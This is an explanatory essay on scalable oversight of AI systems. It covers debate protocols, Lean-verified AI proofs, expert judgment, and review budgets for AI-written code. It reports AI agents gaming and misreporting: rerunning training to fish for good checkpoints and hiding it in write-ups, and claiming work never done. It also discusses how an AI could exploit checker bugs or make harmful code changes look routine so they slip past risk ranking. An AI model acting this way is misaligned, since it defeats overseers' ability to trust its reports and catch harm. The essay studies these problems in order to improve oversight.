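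The same three researchers addressed this case in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, without having to say which is false. The prover then challenges the estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues on one of the smaller claims. If the prover cannot tell which claims are false either, it cannot reliably beat sensible estimates. The estimator can therefore win without finding the flaw, using roughly as much computation as the prover.

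The proof requires the argument to be stable, so that small errors about the smaller claims don't change the answer to the larger one. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out two further weaknesses. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so debaters trained this way could still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. It also ensures only that for each dishonest strategy the prover might choose, the estimator has some strategy that beats it. The estimator may need a different strategy for each, which makes training harder than if the same honest strategy always won.

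Li and colleagues designed a protocol without these two weaknesses. In their example, an AI system called Alice has written a social science paper and must defend a modelling assumption. Everyone agrees the assumption is justified if most of the sound published papers in the field support it. Alice says two-thirds of them do. A second system, Bob, picks one of the papers on her list at random and disputes her claim about it. If fewer than half of the papers support the assumption, Alice has misreported at least one-sixth of all the papers (2/3 − 1/2), which is a quarter of those on her list. Bob therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of choosing a false claim, even though he doesn't know which claims are false.

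Alice may defend that paper by splitting her claim about it in the same way, until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. If each level has 99 claims, there are about 970,000 claims three levels down. If Bob's chance of picking a false claim is always one in four, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one at that level. After 300 debates, Bob would have about a 99% chance of having caught Alice at least once, and the human judge would have assessed 300 claims instead of 970,000.

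Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her. One false report would overturn the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50. The rules let him win instead by showing that the argument is too sensitive to single errors. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, since people should distrust an argument that depends on every one of many uncertain judgments. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, asking people for verdicts without using any knowledge of how they reach them.

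The protocol rejects fragile arguments, even when they are correct. A claim that needs all of 1,000 smaller claims to be true gives Bob only one chance in 1,000 at each level, so repeating the debate takes no less work than checking everything. The hospital's proof is this type of argument. Barnes and Christiano had already suspected that many important decisions would have no argument short or robust enough to verify through debate.

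A fourth result concerns the judge's workload. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. In their basic protocol, the question is what a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates, will output. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs, and the judge looks up that output and those inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most

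log₂(s) + 3 bits.

With a million gates, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which gate Bob has named and three to check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, a slightly extended form of PSPACE. In principle, then, any problem that debate can settle efficiently takes very little of the judge's time.

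This theorem assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and can always name the faulty gate, which is the step the honest debater cannot manage in an obfuscated argument. The open problems Brown-Cohen and colleagues list include debaters with limited computing power, judges whose reasoning the debaters cannot inspect, and whether debates between real language models need so few checks. The experiments with hidden stories did not test any of these protocols, because their debaters only exchanged short speeches.

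All these theorems also define success as the judge reaching the right verdict on the claim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that debaters may lead a person to the right verdict and still influence what the person decides next, by choosing which true evidence to present and how to frame it.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof is fragile, but unlike the social science paper, it need not contain any uncertain judgments. If somebody writes a proof in enough detail, a computer can check all of it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and a relatively small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.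 Because the computer checks every step instead of a sample, the 37% calculation no longer applies and no debater has to find the flaw.

A 2026 proof that no person could have checked by reading put this to the test. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a simple version. Suppose each whole number x above 1 had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. The hypothesis is that the true number of primes up to n never differs from the number predicted by these chances by much more than √n.

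The proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day, without pausing to think, would need about 590 days to read the code. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checking program accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

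The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day. Their announcement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes four checks. The formal statement of the hypothesis had to be right, the code had to compile, the theorem it proved had to match that statement exactly, and the proof had to be valid. The first check was easier because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had written the formal statement before anyone had a proof. Experts had already examined it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

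An overseer who relies on a checker must also consider whether the checker has faults. Aaronson notes that bugs in Lean's kernel have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI system could almost certainly exploit such weaknesses. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore ran several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is sound. The checkers also worked on an inert copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

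On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) describes checks of both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Six different kernels accepted the short one, and its theorems were identical to those in the original. Much of the original length was therefore unnecessary, so the length of the first argument a model finds may be a poor guide to how long the argument has to be. The shortest version was not the easiest to follow, however, and Sernau also posted a "readable" edition of 300,000 lines.

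Formal checking can also find errors that experts have missed. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, which was spread over thousands of journal pages. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had AI agents rewrite the proof as 43 million lines of code. In the process, they found a problem in one of the published arguments and had to prove that part another way. Specialists had the knowledge and training to find the problem, and decades in which to do it.

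### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding it

People can learn from a Lean certificate that a theorem is true, but not why. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied with the Riemann proof only when they can explain and reconstruct its ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. Within days, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements in ordinary mathematical language, but it does not prove any of them outright and takes some of its inputs from the Lean code. A reader who finished the guide would know how the proof proceeds but would still have to trust the computer for much of it.

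People have made more progress with another AI proof from the same month. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if a polynomial takes n bits (each 0 or 1), returns a number between 0 and 1, and isn't nearly constant, then at least one bit has a substantial influence on its value. The minimum size of that influence would depend on the polynomial's degree but not on n. If so, a conventional computer can imitate a quantum one on most random inputs by repeatedly looking up the most influential bit until the answer is almost settled. This rules out exponential quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about random data, where speed is measured by how much of the input each computer must read.

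A research system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof, which PSI announced in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). The proof has a Lean certificate, and human experts have also read and understood it. Four of them explained it in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). Their paper organises the argument around four main steps, connects each to earlier research, and proves a numerically weaker result to make the main ideas clearer. They used Anthropic's public models to help them work through the proof.

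When Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he had not yet understood the proof. He believed it anyway, citing its Lean certificate and the experts who had gone over the proof. Most people already rely on other people's understanding in this way. But with the Riemann hypothesis, they relied on the computer check before anyone understood the proof.

An overseer only needs to know that a claim is true when the decision depends on that claim alone. If a program must return a sorted list, a valid proof that it always does so is enough, however strange the proof. The overseer needs to understand why the claim is true when they have to judge what the proof leaves out. Someone who knows why a hospital's software never repeats a dose can foresee what will happen when the hospital changes its network, or notice that the proof depends on an assumption that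 is false on the wards. An overseer who has only the proof would have to realise that a new one was needed after each change, and ask for it.

### Why the checker needs an exact claim

A proof checker can establish only what somebody has written in its language. The Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how this can go wrong, using two lines of Lean that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in Lean is false. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement. It would not accept a proof of it, but a different mistake could produce a statement that is true, easy to prove and not what anyone meant.

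A Lean expert would spot this mistake quickly because the whole statement fits on two lines. But the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, largely written by AI, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. Reading them would be far easier than reading the 43 million lines of proof, but it would still be a substantial job for a specialist. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since badly garbled definitions would probably have made the theorem impossible to prove.

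People can also misjudge what a certificate covers. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers written by AI, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For around 38 of these, according to the Xena post, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, and in some cases the code proves a result from earlier in the paper. But a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem. Certificates that cover the main result have a good record. Aaronson observed in November that mathematicians had not had to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

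The hospital could use the same method. If the AI system wrote its sixty-page proof in Lean, a computer could check every page, and the overseer would need to read only the theorem and its definitions. Suppose the theorem is that the software never gives two doses for the same order number. Even if the proof is flawless, the patient will receive two doses if a nurse's tablet loses its connection and sends the order again under a new number. A better theorem would also rule out a second dose when an order is repeated for the same drug, patient and time, but it would still have to allow a second dose that a doctor deliberately prescribes.

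Getting this right requires facts about the tablets and some experience of how wards work, so formal checking can remove the reasoning gap but leave the overseer with a knowledge gap or a judgment gap. The work is worth doing for a property that people can define with some effort, such as "no order leads to two doses". Nobody has similarly defined a confirmation screen that tired staff will read properly, so the hospital has no theorem about it to give the computer.

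## Will overseers lack the trained judgment of experts?

The hospital has no theorem about its confirmation screen because the pharmacist who distrusts the screen can't yet say what is wrong with it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was a familiar face. Most people can pick a friend out of a crowd, but few could describe the friend well enough for a stranger to do the same.

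If the pharmacist objected to the screen, an overseer without the same skill would struggle to tell whether the objection came from a well-founded hunch or a dislike of new software.

### When a hunch is worth trusting

Experts' intuitions can also be wrong. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that an expert's intuition is reliable if the expert's surroundings are regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice with feedback (recounted in Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, 2026). A ward pharmacist probably meets both conditions, because the same kinds of mistake recur and the pharmacist often hears about them within days.

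Someone who predicts world politics decades ahead meets neither condition, and Philip Tetlock found in 2005 that expertise tends to fail at such forecasts. Even in medicine, research going back to Paul Meehl in 1954 has shown that simple mechanical rules often beat clinicians who rely on unstructured judgment. An overseer who lacks an expert's intuition therefore has a judgment gap only where that intuition is good, and elsewhere the expert's approval is a poor standard to aim for.

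AI systems can sometimes meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions better than people. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, in a game with fixed rules and a clear result every time. A system with far more practice than any person may form sound intuitions that even human experts lack the experience to form.

### Choosing between experts without being one

An overseer could ask an expert, but apparent experts often disagree, and it is hard for a novice to know which of them to trust. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. In 2001 Alvin Goldman proposed five signs that a novice could use: which expert argues better, whether other experts agree, how people qualified to assess experts rate each one, what interests or biases each has, and how often each has been right before.

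Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these are real signs of reliability and that people use them, but objects that reading them correctly in a hard case takes the expertise that the novice lacks. One such sign is skill in argument, but a well-prepared debater can reply smoothly to every point whether they are a genuine expert or work for an industry with a stake in the question. Levy expects such debaters to outshine genuine experts who are not also good at debating.

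Agreement among experts adds weight to a view only if they reached it with some independence. People who deny climate change often admit that most climate scientists disagree with them and put this down to groupthink. A novice cannot easily rule that out, because scientists do depend on one another, usually for good reasons. A biologist relies on the theory of evolution without being a specialist in it, and co-authors often can't repeat each other's work. The healthy amount of dependence varies between fields, and recognising too much of it takes knowledge of the field. Levy concludes that the signs help people extend their trust from sources they already trust to new ones. People who start out trusting the wrong sources, or don't know whom to trust, get little help from them.

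Agreement is even weaker evidence when the experts are copies of one AI model, since they had the same training and probably make many of the same mistakes. A track record seems more promising, because an overseer can count how often a system was right on questions that have since been settled. But that record is only weak evidence of how well the system will answer new, harder questions.

In debate, the judge relies on the first of Goldman's signs. Debate's designers try to make that sign more trustworthy by using debaters of equal ability, so that neither side wins through better rhetoric alone. Levy offers some support for this approach by granting, in a footnote, that settling a dispute arguably takes less expertise than answering the question from scratch, since the judge can build on whatever both sides accept. It remains an open question whether being right gives a debater an advantage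 that a novice can see.

### Why debate may not help with patterns

Suppose two AI systems debate the confirmation screen. The critic predicts that tired nurses will dismiss it unread, and the defender predicts that they will read it. When pressed, the critic can cite the length of the warning, the position of the button and the colour of the text. The overseer can see all of these, but many good screens have them too. The critic bases its prediction on how the features combine, which it learned from thousands of other screens, and the debate misses this when it examines the features one at a time.

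As with some obfuscated arguments, the critic may well be right but has nothing to show the judge. This is a reason to expect debate to struggle, but it is not an experimental finding.

The critic could try to get around this problem by producing records showing that staff dismissed 400 of 500 similar screens without reading them, which would replace the hunch with a fact the overseer can verify. But the defender would then deny that the screens are similar, and judging similarity takes the skill the overseer lacks. The hospital could instead show the new screen to fifty nurses at the end of a shift and count how many read it. A trial like this settles the matter without relying on anyone's intuition, so it is probably the best remedy wherever it is cheap and safe.

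Researchers have also proposed imitative generalisation for knowledge of this kind. This method searches for written notes that would help people predict the cases in a large dataset, so that people can then apply the notes to new cases. It requires a person or model that can write the pattern down. People also learn patterns by studying examples, without notes, and one experiment has tried this with knowledge that came from a machine.

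### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person, and it learned without human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the activity of its neural network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

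They began with positions in which AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another. At each step t along the two lines, the network's internal activity is a list of numbers, zₜ⁺ for the preferred line and zₜ⁻ for the inferior one. The researchers looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, for which

v · zₜ⁺ is higher than v · zₜ⁻ at every step.

Such a vector represents something the better plan increases, such as the activity of a player's pieces. Reversing the inequality finds things the better plan avoids. The researchers then discarded concepts already present in human games, as well as those that did not help another AI system learn to play similar positions. Finally, they searched for chess positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

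In one of these positions, White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by taking a pawn. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and eases the pressure on the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues found it hard to label such concepts without oversimplifying them. They describe this one only roughly, as piece manoeuvres that span the board, and they did not try to explain the concepts to the grandmasters in words.

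Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's chosen move and the lines it had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, give the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

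| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but one by only a single puzzle. The puzzles after teaching were new and may have been easier or harder than the first set. Every player was taught, so we can't tell how much they would have gained from practice alone. The researchers counted a move as correct only if AlphaZero chose it. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but played something else, which suggests they had learned the idea but did not yet trust it over their own habits.

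The results also varied by concept. For a concept that involved restricting the opponent's pieces, one grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before the teaching and two of four after it. For a concept about giving up material to gain space, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching but missed it in another puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that people, unlike AlphaZero, learn chess through general rules, such as getting the king to safety early, and that these rules influence which ideas they consider.

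The study is good evidence that people can learn some tacit knowledge from a machine through examples, without a debate or a written explanation. But the learners were among the best players in the world, three of them with ratings between 2700 and 2800, and they still missed more than half of the final puzzles. The researchers had also removed the concepts they could not teach to another AI system, so the scores don't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

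The grandmasters could also assume AlphaZero's moves were correct while they studied. An overseer could not safely assume this when learning from the system they are meant to check. If the system chose misleading examples, it would train the overseer to approve bad work. Chess players can also test a new idea by playing it, while many professions have no test as quick.

### What experts noticed in AI-written research

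Research is a profession of this kind, and AI systems have started to attempt it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions from two unpublished papers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model is suited to. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

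The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable, but they firmly rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

Anyone could have spotted some of the faults, such as both papers exceeding the nine-page limit and one having no figures in its main text. Spotting others required knowledge of the field. One author recognised that the detection paper mostly repeated two earlier studies, though a non-expert with a good reading list might have discovered this too.

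The most serious objections concerned the choice of evidence. The agents had tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. After a few signals from inside the model failed to detect the change in the data, one agent concluded that no such signal could work, which the original author called "a huge leap". A careful non-expert might notice the leap once somebody pointed it out, but it takes experience in the field to know whether the agent had tried the promising signals or how many failures would justify giving up.

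The agents had received much of this criticism already. An AI reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues gave them, which saw only the finished paper, had objected that the traits in the personas paper were "hand-picked" and that six failed statistics did not prove the general claim. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the fatal problems alongside many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. A non-expert with the same review would have had most of the right criticisms without knowing which were fatal.

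The agents also faced a small version of the novice/expert problem. One outside AI review tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the other reviewers were much more negative. Both agents gave too much weight to the lenient verdict and cited it in their final reports.

Kirgis and colleagues did not ask any non-experts to review the papers, so we can only infer from the experts' comments what a novice would have missed. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had many of the same failings, though the researchers disagree about whether the cause was poor judgment, a lack of creativity or a tendency to get stuck on an early idea. Because both main papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

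Expert judgment of research isn't especially dependable either. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. Reviewers seldom learn whether they were right, so they lack the feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought necessary. The original authors in Kirgis and colleagues' study had an advantage over ordinary reviewers because they had spent months on the same question and had seen which approaches failed. A panel of conference reviewers may not give an overseer judgment of that quality.

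The agents in that study were mostly honest about their weak results, but those in a test by the research group Epoch AI were not. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a new way of improving a trained model. Their methods were compared with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable's achieved no improvement.

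Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. Fable wrote in its working notes that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its own. Both also described the new methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

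Much of this would be easier for a non-expert to catch than the faults in Kirgis and colleagues' papers. It takes one sentence to explain why picking the best of many runs inflates a score, and a non-expert who had been told this could find the reruns in the logs, given enough time. But recognising that the ideas were old takes knowledge of the literature. An overseer who read only the write-ups would have had little chance of noticing either problem, however good their judgment.

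### Putting expert judgment in writing

Experts can write down some of what they look for, and overseers could then apply it without years of training. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this with ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of American national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 follow-up projects to their own papers, in fields from plasma physics to quantum computing, and stated what a successful paper would have to establish. Claude Opus 5 drafted these requirements as lists of specific questions, and the scientists made 112 edits to the lists.

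Nine AI agents then wrote a paper on each project, and one of them, GPT-6 Astra, also answered the questions about every paper. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. GPT-6 Astra found that 114 failed the test of integrity, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Its own papers had the best integrity record, with 11 of 15 passing. It may have been lenient with its own work, although it found that none of its papers met all the conditions.

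Lee and colleagues describe the scientists' conditions as necessary. A paper that fails them is probably bad, but one that passes could still have a fault that no scientist thought to list. The method is therefore better at justifying rejection than approval, and an overseer has to justify both.

Goldfarb and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Forum AI, want to capture how experts reason as well as what they conclude. Over several hundred hours of interviews, they showed experts examples of AI output and asked what they noticed, what they compared it with, and what would have changed their minds. A small group turned the responses into written standards with rating scales. Other experts applied the standards to new AI answers, and the researchers adjusted an AI judge until its ratings matched the experts' as closely as possible.

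Their first test was on AI answers about the news. They measured agreement between two experts with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts reached 0.83 when sorting sources into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and 0.72 when deciding whether an answer was politically neutral. They reached only 0.65 when deciding which way an answer leaned, just below the minimum of 0.67 that the researchers had set.

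The researchers compared the AI judge's labels with the experts' agreed verdicts using the F1 score, which combines how often the judge's labels are right with the share of true cases it finds. Out of a maximum of 1, the judge scored 0.81 on source type, 0.86 on neutrality and 0.79 on political leaning.

The researchers also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to devise their own ways of rating sources without the experts' standards. In each row below, 1 means perfect agreement with the experts and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

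| Agreement with experts | Claude with expert standards | Claude alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking sources by quality | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Identifying bad sources | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking whole answers by their sourcing | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The standards made a large difference, but the comparison favoured them. Forum AI was testing its own method and had refined its judge against expert-labelled examples, while the coding agents saw no labels and could revise their work only once. The agents also had to guess what the experts meant by a good source, whereas anyone who had read the standards would have known, for instance, that a state-controlled outlet counts as bad. Part of the gain may therefore come from closing a knowledge gap about the experts' rules. Even with the standards, agreement on whole answers was low.

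Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that rating sources is also one of the easier kinds of judgment to write down. They have not yet reported results on factual accuracy, and each new field needs its own experts and standards. Their measurements cannot show how much expertise the standards leave out, because the experts who supplied the correct answers applied the same standards. If no rule covered an experienced editor's bad feeling about an article, neither the experts' labels nor the AI judge's would record that feeling.

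The hospital could interview its pharmacists in the same way and turn their complaints about past screens into a checklist for new ones. The checklist would give an overseer much of what the pharmacists have learned about familiar designs, but the hospital would need to update it whenever the AI system produced a kind of screen that no pharmacist had seen in use.

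## Will overseers have too much work to check?

However good the hospital's checklist is, somebody still needs time to apply it to every screen the AI system produces. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that this shortage of time is the central problem of scalable oversight. People usually justify the field by imagining a very powerful AI system whose actions have subtle properties that no human could understand. Shlegeris accepts that this could happen but thinks it matters more that a system may take too many actions for people to check each one properly, even if they could understand any single action given enough time.

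### A budget for each action

A company that cannot study everything its AI does must decide how much human work to put into checking each action. Shlegeris calls this amount the per-action oversight budget, and it limits how subtle a problem can be before overseers miss it. Suppose an hour of reading reveals a clumsy security hole in a code change, while a well-hidden one takes a specialist a month to find. The company could have a specialist spend a month on one code change, but not on each of ten thousand. On this view, methods such as debate are useful because they help overseers make better judgments in the same time, or equally good ones in less.

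Shlegeris concedes that some actions are so subtle that checking one would cost more than the whole AI project. In that case, it makes no difference whether people could have understood the action with unlimited money. But he expects much of the risk to come from early systems that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would escape notice if the project spent all its money checking it, although the same action could easily get past a reviewer with half an hour. The argument is therefore weaker for systems far more capable than people.

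Even when each judgment is good enough, an oversight process can also fall short because its throughput is too low, meaning the budget does not cover enough judgments, or because its latency is too high, meaning the judgments arrive too late. A hospital reviewer who answers each request in twenty minutes but can check only 24 of the day's 400 changes has a throughput problem. A large committee that checks all 400 but meets only on Fridays has a latency problem, because an urgent correction may wait a week. High latency leaves AI agents idle while they wait for approval, and it makes training less effective when the model keeps changing before its earlier work is judged.

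### What twenty reviewers can catch

Suppose a company's AI systems submit 10,000 code changes a day, and a careful review takes 30 minutes. Reviewing everything would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people working eight hours each. The company has twenty reviewers, who can check 320 changes, or 3.2% of the total. If five of the day's changes are harmful and the reviewers choose at random, the chance that they look at one or more of the five is

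1 − (1 − 0.032)⁵ ≈ 15%.

An assistant that summarises each change might halve the time per review. Or a program might rank the changes by risk, so that the reviewers choose only from the riskiest 1,000. The table assumes that all five harmful changes are in that group.

| How the reviewers work | Chance of reviewing any one harmful change | Chance of reviewing at least one of the five |
|---|---|---|
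| Random checks | 3.2% | 15% |
| Random checks in half the time | 6.4% | 28% |
| Random checks among the riskiest 1,000 | 32% | 85% |
| Both improvements | 64% | 99% |

Ranking helps far more than speed here, but it depends on a stronger assumption, that the system writing the code can't predict how the program ranks changes. If it can, it can make a harmful change resemble a routine one. If all five harmful changes fall outside the top 1,000, the reviewers' chance of seeing one drops from 85% to zero. They could guard against this by spending some of their time on changes that the program rates as safe. If they checked 60 of those a day, and five harmful changes slipped past the ranking every day, they would have about a 63% chance of reviewing at least one harmful change within 30 days.

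Faster reviews help less if they are also less accurate. If reviewers who rely on the summary miss half the harmful changes they would have recognised in a slow review, their chance of catching one falls back to 15%.

Even with the ranking, the reviewers would look at an average of only 1.6 of the five harmful changes each day. That may be enough if one discovery leads the company to investigate the system that wrote the change and find the rest, but not if a single change can do irreversible damage. With random checks, the reviewers would take about a week on average to come across their first harmful change, and by then more than thirty would be in use.

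Ten thousand changes a day is realistic. Anthropic (2026) reported that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day into its main codebase in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day as of September. The company's chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, shows that the daily count passed 10,000 in mid-August and that the September figure was a one-day peak of 30,401. At half an hour each, that day's changes would have needed about 1,900 reviewers.

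### What software companies do about it

Anthropic uses Claude to help review code rather than hiring 1,900 reviewers. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes the process used by the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code and has reviewed most changes at least once before a person looks at them. AI agents search each change for bugs, other agents vote on whether the bugs are real, and a separate pass checks for security problems. A classifier then estimates the risk and determines whether the change needs approval from two people, one or none, although changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team releases changes gradually and can quickly undo them.

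The team aims for most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author. To check that this saves work instead of postponing it, the team tracks incidents and how often it reverses a change. Between June and September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share it reversed fell by more than 40%. The number of reversals therefore probably stayed about the same or rose slightly.

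This is encouraging evidence about ordinary bugs, which tend to become obvious. It is weaker evidence about changes that do harm without breaking anything, because a team reverses a change only when it notices a problem. A hidden security hole could stay in the code for months without affecting the figures.

Many companies that adopted AI coding tools had humans do more of the reviewing, and their reviewers became a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, comparing those that adopted the tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents led firms to write 30% more lines of code and submit 23% more changes for review. But the firms did not complete significantly more planned tasks, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and involved more comments,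 and reviewers sent code back for revision more often.

When there is more work than reviewers can check, the work may queue or the checks may become less careful. The firms in Chen and Stratton's data seem mostly to have let work queue, which reduces their output but preserves some scrutiny. A company racing its competitors has a strong reason to check less carefully instead.

### Many cheap labels or a few careful ones

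Developers face a similar choice when they train a model on human judgments (labels), between buying many quick labels and buying a few careful ones. Shlegeris wanted to know how this trade-off changes as models grow. If larger models need fewer examples to learn, developers could spend much more on each one.

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested the trade-off on yes-or-no language tasks, using models that are now several generations old. A small model provided the cheap labels, some of them wrong, and the datasets' own answers served as the careful ones. A careful label cost one unit of an imaginary currency, and a cheap one cost a tenth. The researchers trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on cheap labels and then on careful ones.

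The best way to spend the budget depended on its size. With 64 units or less, buying only cheap labels worked best, because the researchers could not afford enough careful ones to teach the model much. Between 256 and 512 units, a mixture worked best. From 1,024 units upward, they could buy enough careful labels to do without the cheap ones. In one set of results, accuracy was 70% with 65 units of cheap labels, 77% with 257 units when nine-tenths of the labels were cheap, and 87% with 4,097 units of careful labels. At the lower end of the middle range, saving the careful labels for the examples the model was least certain about also helped.

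On a separate test of general knowledge, it took fewer careful labels to draw out most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge than to do the same for the 8B model. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, but it supports Shlegeris's suggestion that developers of powerful models might be better off with fewer, more expensive labels. If the purpose were to train the system rather than to catch the day's harmful changes, the twenty reviewers in the example might do more good by each spending a whole day on a different change.

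There are two reasons for caution. The models had already largely learned what the tasks required, so training only had to bring that knowledge out. The cheap labels also came from a small model, whose mistakes may not resemble those of a hurried person.

### When a model learns to pass a quick check

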